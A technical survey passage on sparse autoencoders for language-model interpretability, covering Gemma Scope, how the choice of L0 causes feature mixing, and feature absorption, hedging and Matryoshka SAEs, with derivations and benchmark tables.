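Many researchers use JumpReLU SAEs without training one, because DeepMind has released two large collections. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published the first, Gemma Scope, which covers every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team released it even though they had moved away from fundamental work on SAEs, as Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges.

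Gemma Scope 2 also uses JumpReLU, but with a target for L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the penalty as

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{\text{L0}_{\text{target}}} \bigl( \text{L0} - \text{L0}_{\text{target}} \bigr)^2.$$

They chose the factor in front so that the pressure would roughly match that of the ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. But by this formula it is four times as strong at that point, and the two match when L0 is 25% above the target. The error affects what a given λ means, but not the L0 at which the penalty is zero.

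A second, smaller penalty applies to latents that activate frequently. It adapts the team's earlier method, which replaced the whole sparsity penalty with a penalty on how often latents activate. McDougall and colleagues kept DeepMind's band width of 0.001 and its learning rate, but increased λ over the first 50,000 steps instead of the first 10,000. Most layers have SAEs with targets of 10 and 100, and four selected layers in each model have SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150.

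The collection also includes models that span several layers, which the team builds by joining the single-layer SAEs. A joined model at first has many more active latents than wanted. Training therefore starts with a high L0 target and lowers it to the final value over 50,000 steps, so that the existing latents can adapt gradually.

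## What happens when too few or too many latents may fire

TopK, BatchTopK and a JumpReLU penalty with a target all let a researcher set L0, but they don't determine which value is best. Most researchers have treated the choice as a trade-off between shorter lists of latents at a lower L0 and better reconstruction at a higher one. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. If about 11 features are active on a typical input, an SAE needs about 11 active latents. Any other number changes the directions the SAE learns as well as how many it uses.

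### Toy models with a known true L0

The argument starts with artificial data, where the true L0 is known. The smaller toy model has five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

BatchTopK allows a fractional average L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE with an L0 of 2 and another with 1.8. The first learned all five features exactly. The second started with the correct dictionary but moved away from it during training. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, but no components of one another. When the correlation was reversed, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same latents gained a negative component of feature 0. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7,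 and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, since many pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" direction, because texts about one are seldom about the other. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Adding this latent's direction would also subtract some of the Harry Potter direction, and the reverse of a feature's direction may not correspond to anything the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAEs has often worked poorly.

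The larger toy model has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

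The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to the same L0. Its error was 4.88.

The second figure is roughly what one would expect. An average input contains about 11 features, each at a strength near 1, and the SAE can include only 5. The 6 or so it leaves out tend to be the weaker ones, with an average squared strength of about 0.8, so the error should be about 4.8. A mixed latent can lower the error because it supplies parts of several features at once. If two features often occur together, a latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs both when both are present, but introduces some error when only one is.

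This is a serious problem for the sparsity–reconstruction curve. On that plot, the hand-built SAE looks worse than the trained one when L0 is below 11, although its dictionary is perfect. If a researcher invented a training method that found exactly the right features and tested it at an L0 of 5, it would score worse, and they would probably abandon it. The mismatch is greatest at an L0 of 1. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same toy model, the trained SAE's latents have virtually no relation to the true features at that L0, yet its error is still lower than the hand-built SAE's.

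The evidence that TopK outperforms ReLU SAEs, and that BatchTopK outperforms TopK, comes largely from plots of reconstruction error against L0. The toy result implies that when L0 is below its true value, a lower error could come from better features or from more effective mixing of features, and we can't tell which from the plot. At or above the true L0, a correct dictionary reconstructs the toy data almost perfectly, so a mixed dictionary can match it but not beat it by much. The toy result doesn't show that TopK or BatchTopK learns worse latents.

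### The proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that too low an L0 rewards mixing. Their simplest case has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles and with strength 1 when present. The SAE has two latents, of which only one may be active at a time. Feature 1 is present alone on 40% of inputs, both features are present on another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The second latent points along feature 2, and the first points along

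$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}.$$

With α = 1, each latent has its own feature. A lower α mixes some of feature 2 into the first latent. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and there are no biases, so the reconstruction is the input's projection onto whichever latent is active. When that is the first latent, the squared errors are

$$\text{feature 1 alone: } \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}, \qquad \text{both features: } \frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

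| Input | Share of inputs | Error, separate (α = 1) | Error, mixed (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

Mixing cuts the expected loss by more than half, and 0.6 is close to the best α if the second latent stays fixed. But a different dictionary would reduce the loss to zero. Feature 2 never appears alone in this example, so the mixed SAE never uses its second latent. If the first latent stayed on feature 1 and the second pointed halfway between the two features, one active latent would be enough to reconstruct each input perfectly. The conclusion still holds because this dictionary also mixes features, although only in the second latent, while the first represents feature 1 alone.

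The general version covers any number of features under TopK. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent *i* slightly towards feature *j*, by an amount ε. The tilt helps on inputs where latent *i* is active and feature *j* is present but has missed the top k, because latent *i* now supplies a little of what is missing. Call this event A, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. The expected loss then changes at the rate

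$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\, P(A)\, \mathbb{E}[\, m_i m_j \mid A \,].$$

On all other inputs, the harm grows only as ε², which is negligible for a small tilt. The rate is therefore negative whenever event A can happen, so gradient descent should move away from the correct dictionary, as it did for the SAE with an L0 of 1.8.

### Where the proof and the trained SAEs disagree

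Taken literally, the formula predicts that any two features that sometimes occur together will mix positively. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the five-feature model with correlations from −0.5 to 0.5 and L0 held at 1.8, they found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing below it. In a remark on the proof, they attribute the sign to the correlation, but both strengths are positive in event A, so the expectation can't be negative. The proof shows that the correct dictionary is unstable for the SAE it describes, but it doesn't explain the experimental results.

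The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably accounts for the difference. Suppose feature 2 is present at strength 1 on 40% of inputs and no latent represents it. The bias can reduce the error by adding 0.4 of feature 2 to every reconstruction. This leaves a remainder of +0.6 when the feature is present and −0.4 when it is absent. Tilting latent 1 towards feature 2 helps only if the average remainder is positive on inputs where latent 1 is active.

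| Share of latent 1's inputs that contain feature 2 | Average remainder | Expected mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (positive correlation) | +0.2 | Positive |
| 40% (no correlation) | 0 | None |
| 20% (negative correlation) | −0.2 | Negative |

This matches what the trained SAEs did. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) also found direct evidence that the bias behaves this way. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned one feature cleanly, and the decoder bias contained the other at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained that feature. The proof's tied encoder seems to matter less, because the gain from a small tilt comes entirely from the decoder direction.

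The proof also uses TopK, while the experiments used BatchTopK. With a large batch, BatchTopK acts much like a fixed threshold, so whether it drops feature 2 hardly depends on which other features are present. TopK with k = 1 drops feature 2 only when some other feature is present. The resulting error occurs exactly on the inputs where other latents are active, and a constant bias cannot cancel it. TopK SAEs might therefore mix even uncorrelated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately, but they expect their results to carry over because the two designs are similar.

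### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

With too many active latents, many wrong dictionaries reconstruct the input as well as the right one, although the error no longer favours mixing. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the latents' directions are (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). If feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, activations of about 1.14 and 0.33 reconstruct it exactly. Two latents are then active for one feature, and each latent's direction has a component along the other feature. If the SAE may use both latents on every input, these wrong directions do not increase its reconstruction error.

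An L1 penalty would still favour the correct dictionary here, because those activations add up to 1.47, while the correct latent's activation would be only 1. A TopK SAE with too large a k has no such penalty. This penalty may be another reason L1 SAEs on simple toy data tend to settle near the true L0.

An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes how setting L0 too low damages latents differently from setting it too high. Its toy model has 20 features, one of which is positively correlated with all the others, and the post puts the true L0 at about 5. With an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the correlated feature into every other latent. With an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly off, without any systematic pattern. With an L0 of 8, most latents were completely broken.

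Letting far too many latents fire can be as bad as letting too few fire. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports an extreme case in which 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data had about ten times as many active latents as active features. Their reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine similarity between a latent and its closest feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, and none of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary.

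Those SAEs had a sparsity penalty, so a penalty does not always get an SAE out of this state. Plascencia covered only ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, and other settings might do better. The result is also a reason for caution about the two-feature proof, because knowing which dictionary has the lowest loss doesn't tell us which one training will produce. In the simple case with known minima, the lowest-loss solution merges features that occur together, yet none of the 200 SAEs merged them.

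### Starting too low and starting too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training on the 50-feature model. They moved it steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and held it there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

Their explanation is that a low L0 pushes the latents into particular mixtures of features, and small training steps don't undo this once L0 is corrected. A high L0 doesn't push them in a comparable way, so they can still change. This is plausible, but the proof shows only that the correct dictionary is unstable when L0 is too low. It doesn't show that a mixed dictionary is stable when L0 is correct. The SAE also had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0 to recover, and a longer run would better test whether the damage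 is permanent.

L1 training with a gradually rising λ, Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe and the multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2 already start with L0 above its final value and lower it, mostly for other reasons. Standard TopK keeps k constant, which should be safe if k is right, but a researcher who plans to adjust k during training would do better to start with k too high.

The earlier post suggests a way to avoid choosing a single value, which is to add two reconstruction losses with different limits:

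$$\mathcal{L}(k = 4) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(k = 8)$$

Here λ is only the weight on the second loss. On the 20-feature model, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that an SAE trained with λ = 1 still mixed features noticeably, while one trained with λ = 20 recovered all of them. The post's interpretation is that the loss with the lower limit rules out the degenerate solutions, and the loss with the higher limit counteracts the mixing. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK has the same form but gives the larger k a weight of only 1/8, so it may not have this benefit. There is also no reason to expect a weight of 20 to suit a language model.

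### Looking for mixing in the decoder

Without known features, a researcher needs some other sign that L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between the SAE's own decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr|$$

The sum runs over all pairs of the $n$ latents. If the true features are nearly at right angles, clean latents will be too. If many latents contain a bit of the same frequent feature, their directions all shift toward that feature. Two latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature, and are otherwise at right angles, have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The absolute value means that negative mixing also counts.

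On the 50-feature toy model, the measure was lowest at an L0 of 11, as hoped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same data. The minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. So the right L0 depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the data. Even at that L0, the latents still mixed some features, because having too few latents also causes mixing.

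$c_{\text{dec}}$ is useful only for comparing trained SAEs that differ in L0 and little else, because a low value does not show that the latents are correct. Random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so an untrained decoder would score very well. The measure also does not depend on the encoder, so it cannot detect latents that have good directions but fire on the wrong inputs.

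### The case for an L0 near 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the measure to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens, at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They did three training runs for each L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The Gemma curve was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0s, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. In both models the measure rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probing performance with 16 latents also peaked around there. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250.

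Most SAEs in use are much sparser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the reported L0 of public SAEs that are in both the software library SAELens and the website Neuronpedia, and found that most were below 100. SAEBench's recommended range stops at 200, and the highest target for Gemma Scope 2's single-layer SAEs is 150. If the estimate is right, researchers have been getting short, readable lists of latents partly by making each latent less accurate.

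The evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is stronger than the evidence for any particular L0. Where $c_{\text{dec}}$ has no clear minimum, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the "elbow", the point just before it rises sharply. Part of the reason for trusting the elbow is that it coincides with the L0 where probing performance peaks, so the two measures are not fully independent in these cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, alongside probing where labelled concepts exist. They think it will be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where such labels are often missing.

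Latents that mix features would cause poor probing results at low L0, but such results don't prove that mixing occurred. An SAE with an L0 of 10 leaves most of the information in an activation out of its latents, so a probe would do worse even if each remaining latent represented a single feature.

The claim about public SAEs also goes beyond the data. The collection covers many models, layers and dictionary sizes, but the sweeps cover only a few layers of two small models. The right L0 changes with dictionary size even in the toy model, so those SAEs should not all be held to an L0 of 200.

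Finding L0 this way requires training an SAE at each candidate value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to automate the search in a single run. Their procedure starts with a high L0, checks every 100 steps how $c_{\text{dec}}$ responded to the last change, and adjusts L0 accordingly. It worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the curve is so flat above the elbow that the search easily overshoots. Overshooting is a problem because training at too low an L0, even temporarily, can damage the SAE.

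### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a different criterion. Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each activation, the message must state which latents are active and how strongly, so its length in bits is at most about

$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 n),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $n$ is the number of latents. Lowering L0 shortens the message. But reaching the same accuracy with fewer active latents usually takes a larger dictionary, which makes each latent's index longer. The method picks the SAE with the shortest message among those that are equally accurate, a version of the minimum description length principle.

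For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the message length is 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a lookup table with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and put its length at 13,993 bits. They multiply the 7 bits by the length of the index, but the formula adds them. Adding gives 2,006 bits, which is 1.4 times the SAE's length instead of 10 times. Only the SAE's message loses information, which they acknowledge makes the comparison slightly unfair.

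In practice the method has five steps:

1. Set a maximum acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that all reach it.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Calculate the message length from how often each rounded value occurs.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest message.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The chosen SAE had latents that looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. SAEs with a higher L0 and fewer latents learned small fragments, while those with a lower L0 and more latents learned nearly whole digits. The strokes are the most sensible parts to a human eye, though digits are much easier than language.

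Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given size. It compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error. The method therefore chooses L0 and size together, while their approach chooses L0 once the size is set. Both require a series of trained SAEs.

Researchers also disagree about which set of latents is correct. Suppose two binary features are each present on 40% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent per feature, or three latents that never fire together: one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair. Both reconstruct the data perfectly.

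| Both features present on | Two latents: L0 | Two latents: bits | Three latents: L0 | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of inputs (independent) | 0.80 | 1.94 | 0.64 | 2.22 |
| 36% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.80 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 1.43 |

Minimising L0 always favours the three latents. Minimising description length favours the two real features when they are independent, but three latents when they are strongly correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider that reasonable, since a very common combination may deserve its own latent. It would be a mistake on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view, because the SAE should find the two features that the data contain.

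### Tests from 2026

*SynthSAEBench* tests Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim on harder data than the toy models, with 16,384 features, some arranged in hierarchies, and a true L0 of 34. As L0 rose, latents missed their features less often but also fired more often when the features were absent. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, an L0 of 25 seemed a good setting for most designs. An L0 below 34 is expected here because the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered the latents' accuracy as detectors, which fits the account of mixing. But no L0 gave nearly perfect latents, so on more realistic data, choosing L0 well removes only some of the errors.

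*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with k set to 20 and 100. The scores below are the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents. The Matryoshka design trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

| Design | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
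| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

All four designs found better directions with k at about three times the true L0 than with k at about 60% of it. This supports the idea that setting k too low is worse than setting it too high. With only two settings, the comparison can't show whether k = 34, the true L0, would have been better than either. The score also doesn't measure whether the latents fire at the right times.

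*Shaped SAEs* (2026) compared k values of 40, 80, 160 and 320 on language models, using a new SAE design with about 16,000 latents. A k of 320 was best in every setting on SAE Probes, a version of the probing benchmark used for the estimate of 200. On SAEBench, it was among the best values but not always the best. These results also support a higher L0 than most public SAEs have, but they show no peak near 200, and the best value could be above 320.

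The probing scores can be unreliable for comparing similar SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar SAE variants three times each and scored them with SAE Probes. With 16 latents per probe, the number used in the L0 sweeps, a different variant scored highest in each of the three rounds of training. Probes with one or five latents separated the variants better. The sweeps compared SAEs that differed far more than these four, so the drop at very low L0 is probably real, but the exact position of the peak is much less certain.

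L0 may also matter less than the number of latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues estimated mixing by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing the training, and measuring how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. They tested BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values from about 5 to 200. Mixing increased when L0 was very low, but the number of latents had a much larger effect. This test is designed to detect features that had no latent of their own, so it could miss mixing between features that each have one. In the toy models, too low an L0 causes that second kind of mixing.

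## Why counting latents does not prevent feature absorption

Even with enough latents and a sensible L0, an SAE can learn a latent that stays off on inputs where its feature is present. This happens when a specific feature always occurs with a more general one, as the word "short" always occurs with "starts with S". The SAE can then activate one fewer latent by building the general feature into the specific latent and leaving the general latent off. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this feature absorption. A limit or penalty on the number of active latents does not prevent it, because absorption lowers that number.

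### What absorption saves

Suppose feature A is "starts with S" and feature B is "the word is 'short'". A often occurs without B, but B never occurs without A. Their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs every input exactly. When both features are present, both latents have activation 1, so L1 and L0 are both 2.

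The SAE's specific latent could instead point halfway between A and B. An activation of √2 then reproduces A + B exactly with the general latent off, so L1 falls to √2 and L0 falls to 1. Inputs with A alone still use the general latent and are also reconstructed perfectly. Both penalties therefore favour this dictionary, even though its general latent is off when A and B occur together.

| Both features present | General latent | Specific latent | L1 | L0 |
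|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of A absorbed | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| All of A absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the L1 loss. In their proof, the loss falls from 2 to 1 because they let the specific latent's decoder vector grow longer as it takes in A. If the vector's length is fixed, as in the standard recipe, the loss still falls, but only to √2.

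The general latent's decoder direction still points exactly along A, but its encoder gains a negative component along B that cancels its response to A when B is present. Inspecting only that latent's decoder direction would therefore not reveal the absorption.

The table also shows that L1 falls with every small step towards absorption, while L0 falls only when the general latent switches off completely. This difference matters when feature strengths vary, because a single latent cannot change the ratio of A to B. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found complete absorption when all strengths were fixed. When they let the general feature's strength vary, inputs with both features at strength 1 activated the general latent at 0.22 and the specific latent at 1.27. This partial absorption clearly lowers L1, to 1.49, but leaves L0 at 2. When the general feature's strength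 dropped to 0.75, its latent switched off.

### The incentive under TopK

In a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty, the penalty falls by λ each time absorption switches off a latent. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k slots for another feature. Suppose k is 2 and an input contains A, B and an unrelated feature C, all at strength 1. If each feature has its own latent, the SAE must leave one feature out, which gives a squared error of 1. With absorption, one latent can represent A + B and the other can represent C, so the error is zero.

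Training can probably reach this solution gradually. When the general latent misses the top k, the specific latent reduces the error by tilting towards A. The same pressure causes mixing when L0 is too low. When the general latent makes the top k, the two latents together now supply too much of A, so the encoder learns to lower the general latent's value when B is present. The general latent then misses the top k more often, which strengthens the tilt.

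If k is large enough for every feature present, absorption has no benefit in this example. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty, but its k was slightly too low. Their data had 12 features, of which an average of 2.14 were present, and k was 2. With complete absorption, the SAE needs an average of only 1.9 active latents, which is within that limit. The experiment therefore shows that absorption can occur without L1, but not that it would occur in a BatchTopK SAE with a large enough k. An SAE trained on a language model, however, always has some error left to reduce, so a slot freed by absorption is always useful.

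An L0 penalty can also remove specific latents instead of putting gaps in general ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is a different failure. They consider *k* related features that are active together, where each is the sum of a shared direction and a detail of size α. One latent per feature costs *k*λ and leaves no error. A single latent for the shared direction costs λ but leaves an error of *k*α², so it is cheaper when

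$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three features with α = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.375. If only one of the features is present, the specific latent is favoured at every λ. This applies to "short", since a word cannot be two words at once. The formula compares only these two dictionaries, but SAEs can also learn a mixture of shared and detailed latents. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the switch occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

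### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in a language model using a concept with a known right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They searched the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction best matched each probe. These are JumpReLU SAEs trained with an L0 penalty, so the experiment directly tests whether penalising the number of active latents prevents absorption.

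No SAE's latents matched the probes. At low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words, while at high L0 they missed fewer words but fired on the wrong letter more often. The average F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the 200 or so suggested by decoder similarity and probes with 16 latents. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages, because the best value differed between letters.

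The main example in "A is for Absorption" comes from a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

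The low cosine similarity is expected if "short" is a much stronger feature than "starts with S". With strengths of 8 and 1, for example, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the weaker feature. Absorption then lowers L1 from 9 to 8.06, which removes nearly all of the general latent's contribution of 1.

Chanin and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the language model uses the S direction in latent 1085's decoder. Zeroing the latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the S direction from the decoder beforehand, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the absorbed S direction.

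They then measured how often this happens:

1. Find the latent, or the few latents, that together detect a letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of them stay off although the probe identifies the letter correctly.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count a case of absorption if the most important latent points at least slightly along the probe direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

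The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Every SAE tested had some absorption, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. A smaller set of L1 and TopK SAEs on other models also had absorption. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent still fires weakly. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by layer 18 the model has moved the information about the first letter to another position in the text.

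### Why gaps mislead a reader

People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For latent 6510, these are words that start with S, and nobody could tell from reading them that "short" is missing. Automated interpretability scoring could easily miss the gap too, because "short" makes up very little of a random sample of text. Finding the gap requires an independent list of cases where the latent should fire. Such a list is easy to make for first letters but hard for something like deception, where a researcher might want a latent precisely because there are few reliable labels. A "deception" latent could fire on most lies but not on a kind of lie that has its own latent.

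Feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a broad one, is less misleading when the division follows a clear rule. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A person can understand both and combine them. No comparable rule explains why a "starts with S" latent should not activate on "short".

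Gaps could also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The averages hid large differences between words, with some changing completely and others not at all. Absorption would explain the unaffected words, although the team did not test whether it was the cause in each case.

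### Hedging in SAEs with too few latents

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, shows that having too few latents causes a different error, called hedging. If feature B has no latent of its own, the latent for feature A can reduce the reconstruction error by including some of B.

In one example, an SAE has a single latent, and feature A appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature B on another 10%. Including 0.3 of B for every 1 of A in the latent's direction lowers the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.07, for the same reason that mixing features lowers it when L0 is too low. An L1 penalty hardly changes the best direction, because B occurs only with A and including it does not make the latent fire more often.

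The sparsity penalty matters more when B can occur alone. In a toy model where A and B were positively correlated, a weak L1 penalty allowed hedging but a stronger one removed it, because a latent that includes B also fires when B appears alone, which adds to the penalty. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of B, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest this is because L1 discourages hedging between positively correlated features. This may be one advantage of L1 over fixing the number of active latents.

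They also saw signs of hedging in a real SAE after adding one latent and continuing to train it. The new latent fired on CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. It had apparently included some of the CSS feature before that feature had its own latent. Even the largest SAEs tested, with 65,536 latents, showed some hedging.

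Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. Shrinking the dictionary therefore reduces the gaps in the general latent's activation but mixes more of the specific feature into it, and enlarging the dictionary has the opposite effect.

### Making small groups of latents work alone

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use nested groups to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the input as well as they can on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

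$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes, and the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, across the whole dictionary, and every group uses that selection.

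Suppose the latent for A is in the small group and the latent for B is outside it. On an input with both features, separate latents leave the small group with an error of 1, because it has no latent for B. With absorption, the latent for A is off, so the small group reconstructs neither feature and its error is 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so the total loss is now lower with separate latents. Nesting helps only when a group contains the latent for A but not the one for B. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every group contains both, and nesting does nothing to stop absorption.

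A small model trained on children's stories shows the effect. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the latent for female words no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for both names, but it still had a general latent that fired on them.

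On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the difference was large. The results below are for an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better than BatchTopK at detecting known concepts with a single latent and at removing one concept without disturbing others. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. Their lower explained variance is expected, since absorption helps an SAE reconstruct inputs efficiently with few latents. At higher L0, they damaged the language model's predictions about as much as other SAEs did. Training took about 50% longer. On a chess-playing model, the nested groups made no clear difference to how well the latents matched known features of the board, and Matryoshka SAEs did slightly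 worse than other designs at high L0.

### Why the gain comes from the nesting

Both SAEs in the Gemma comparison select latents with BatchTopK and have the same average L0, so the sparsity rule cannot explain the difference. Bussmann and colleagues also trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order. In their toy model, both SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and again only the nested SAE kept its general latents active when specific features were present.

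Absorption also varied with the amount of nesting, even though all the versions used BatchTopK as the sparsity rule. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with one group. Three groups gave more absorption than five, and ten gave slightly less than five, but ten also lowered interpretability scores and damaged the model's predictions more. Giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss increased absorption.

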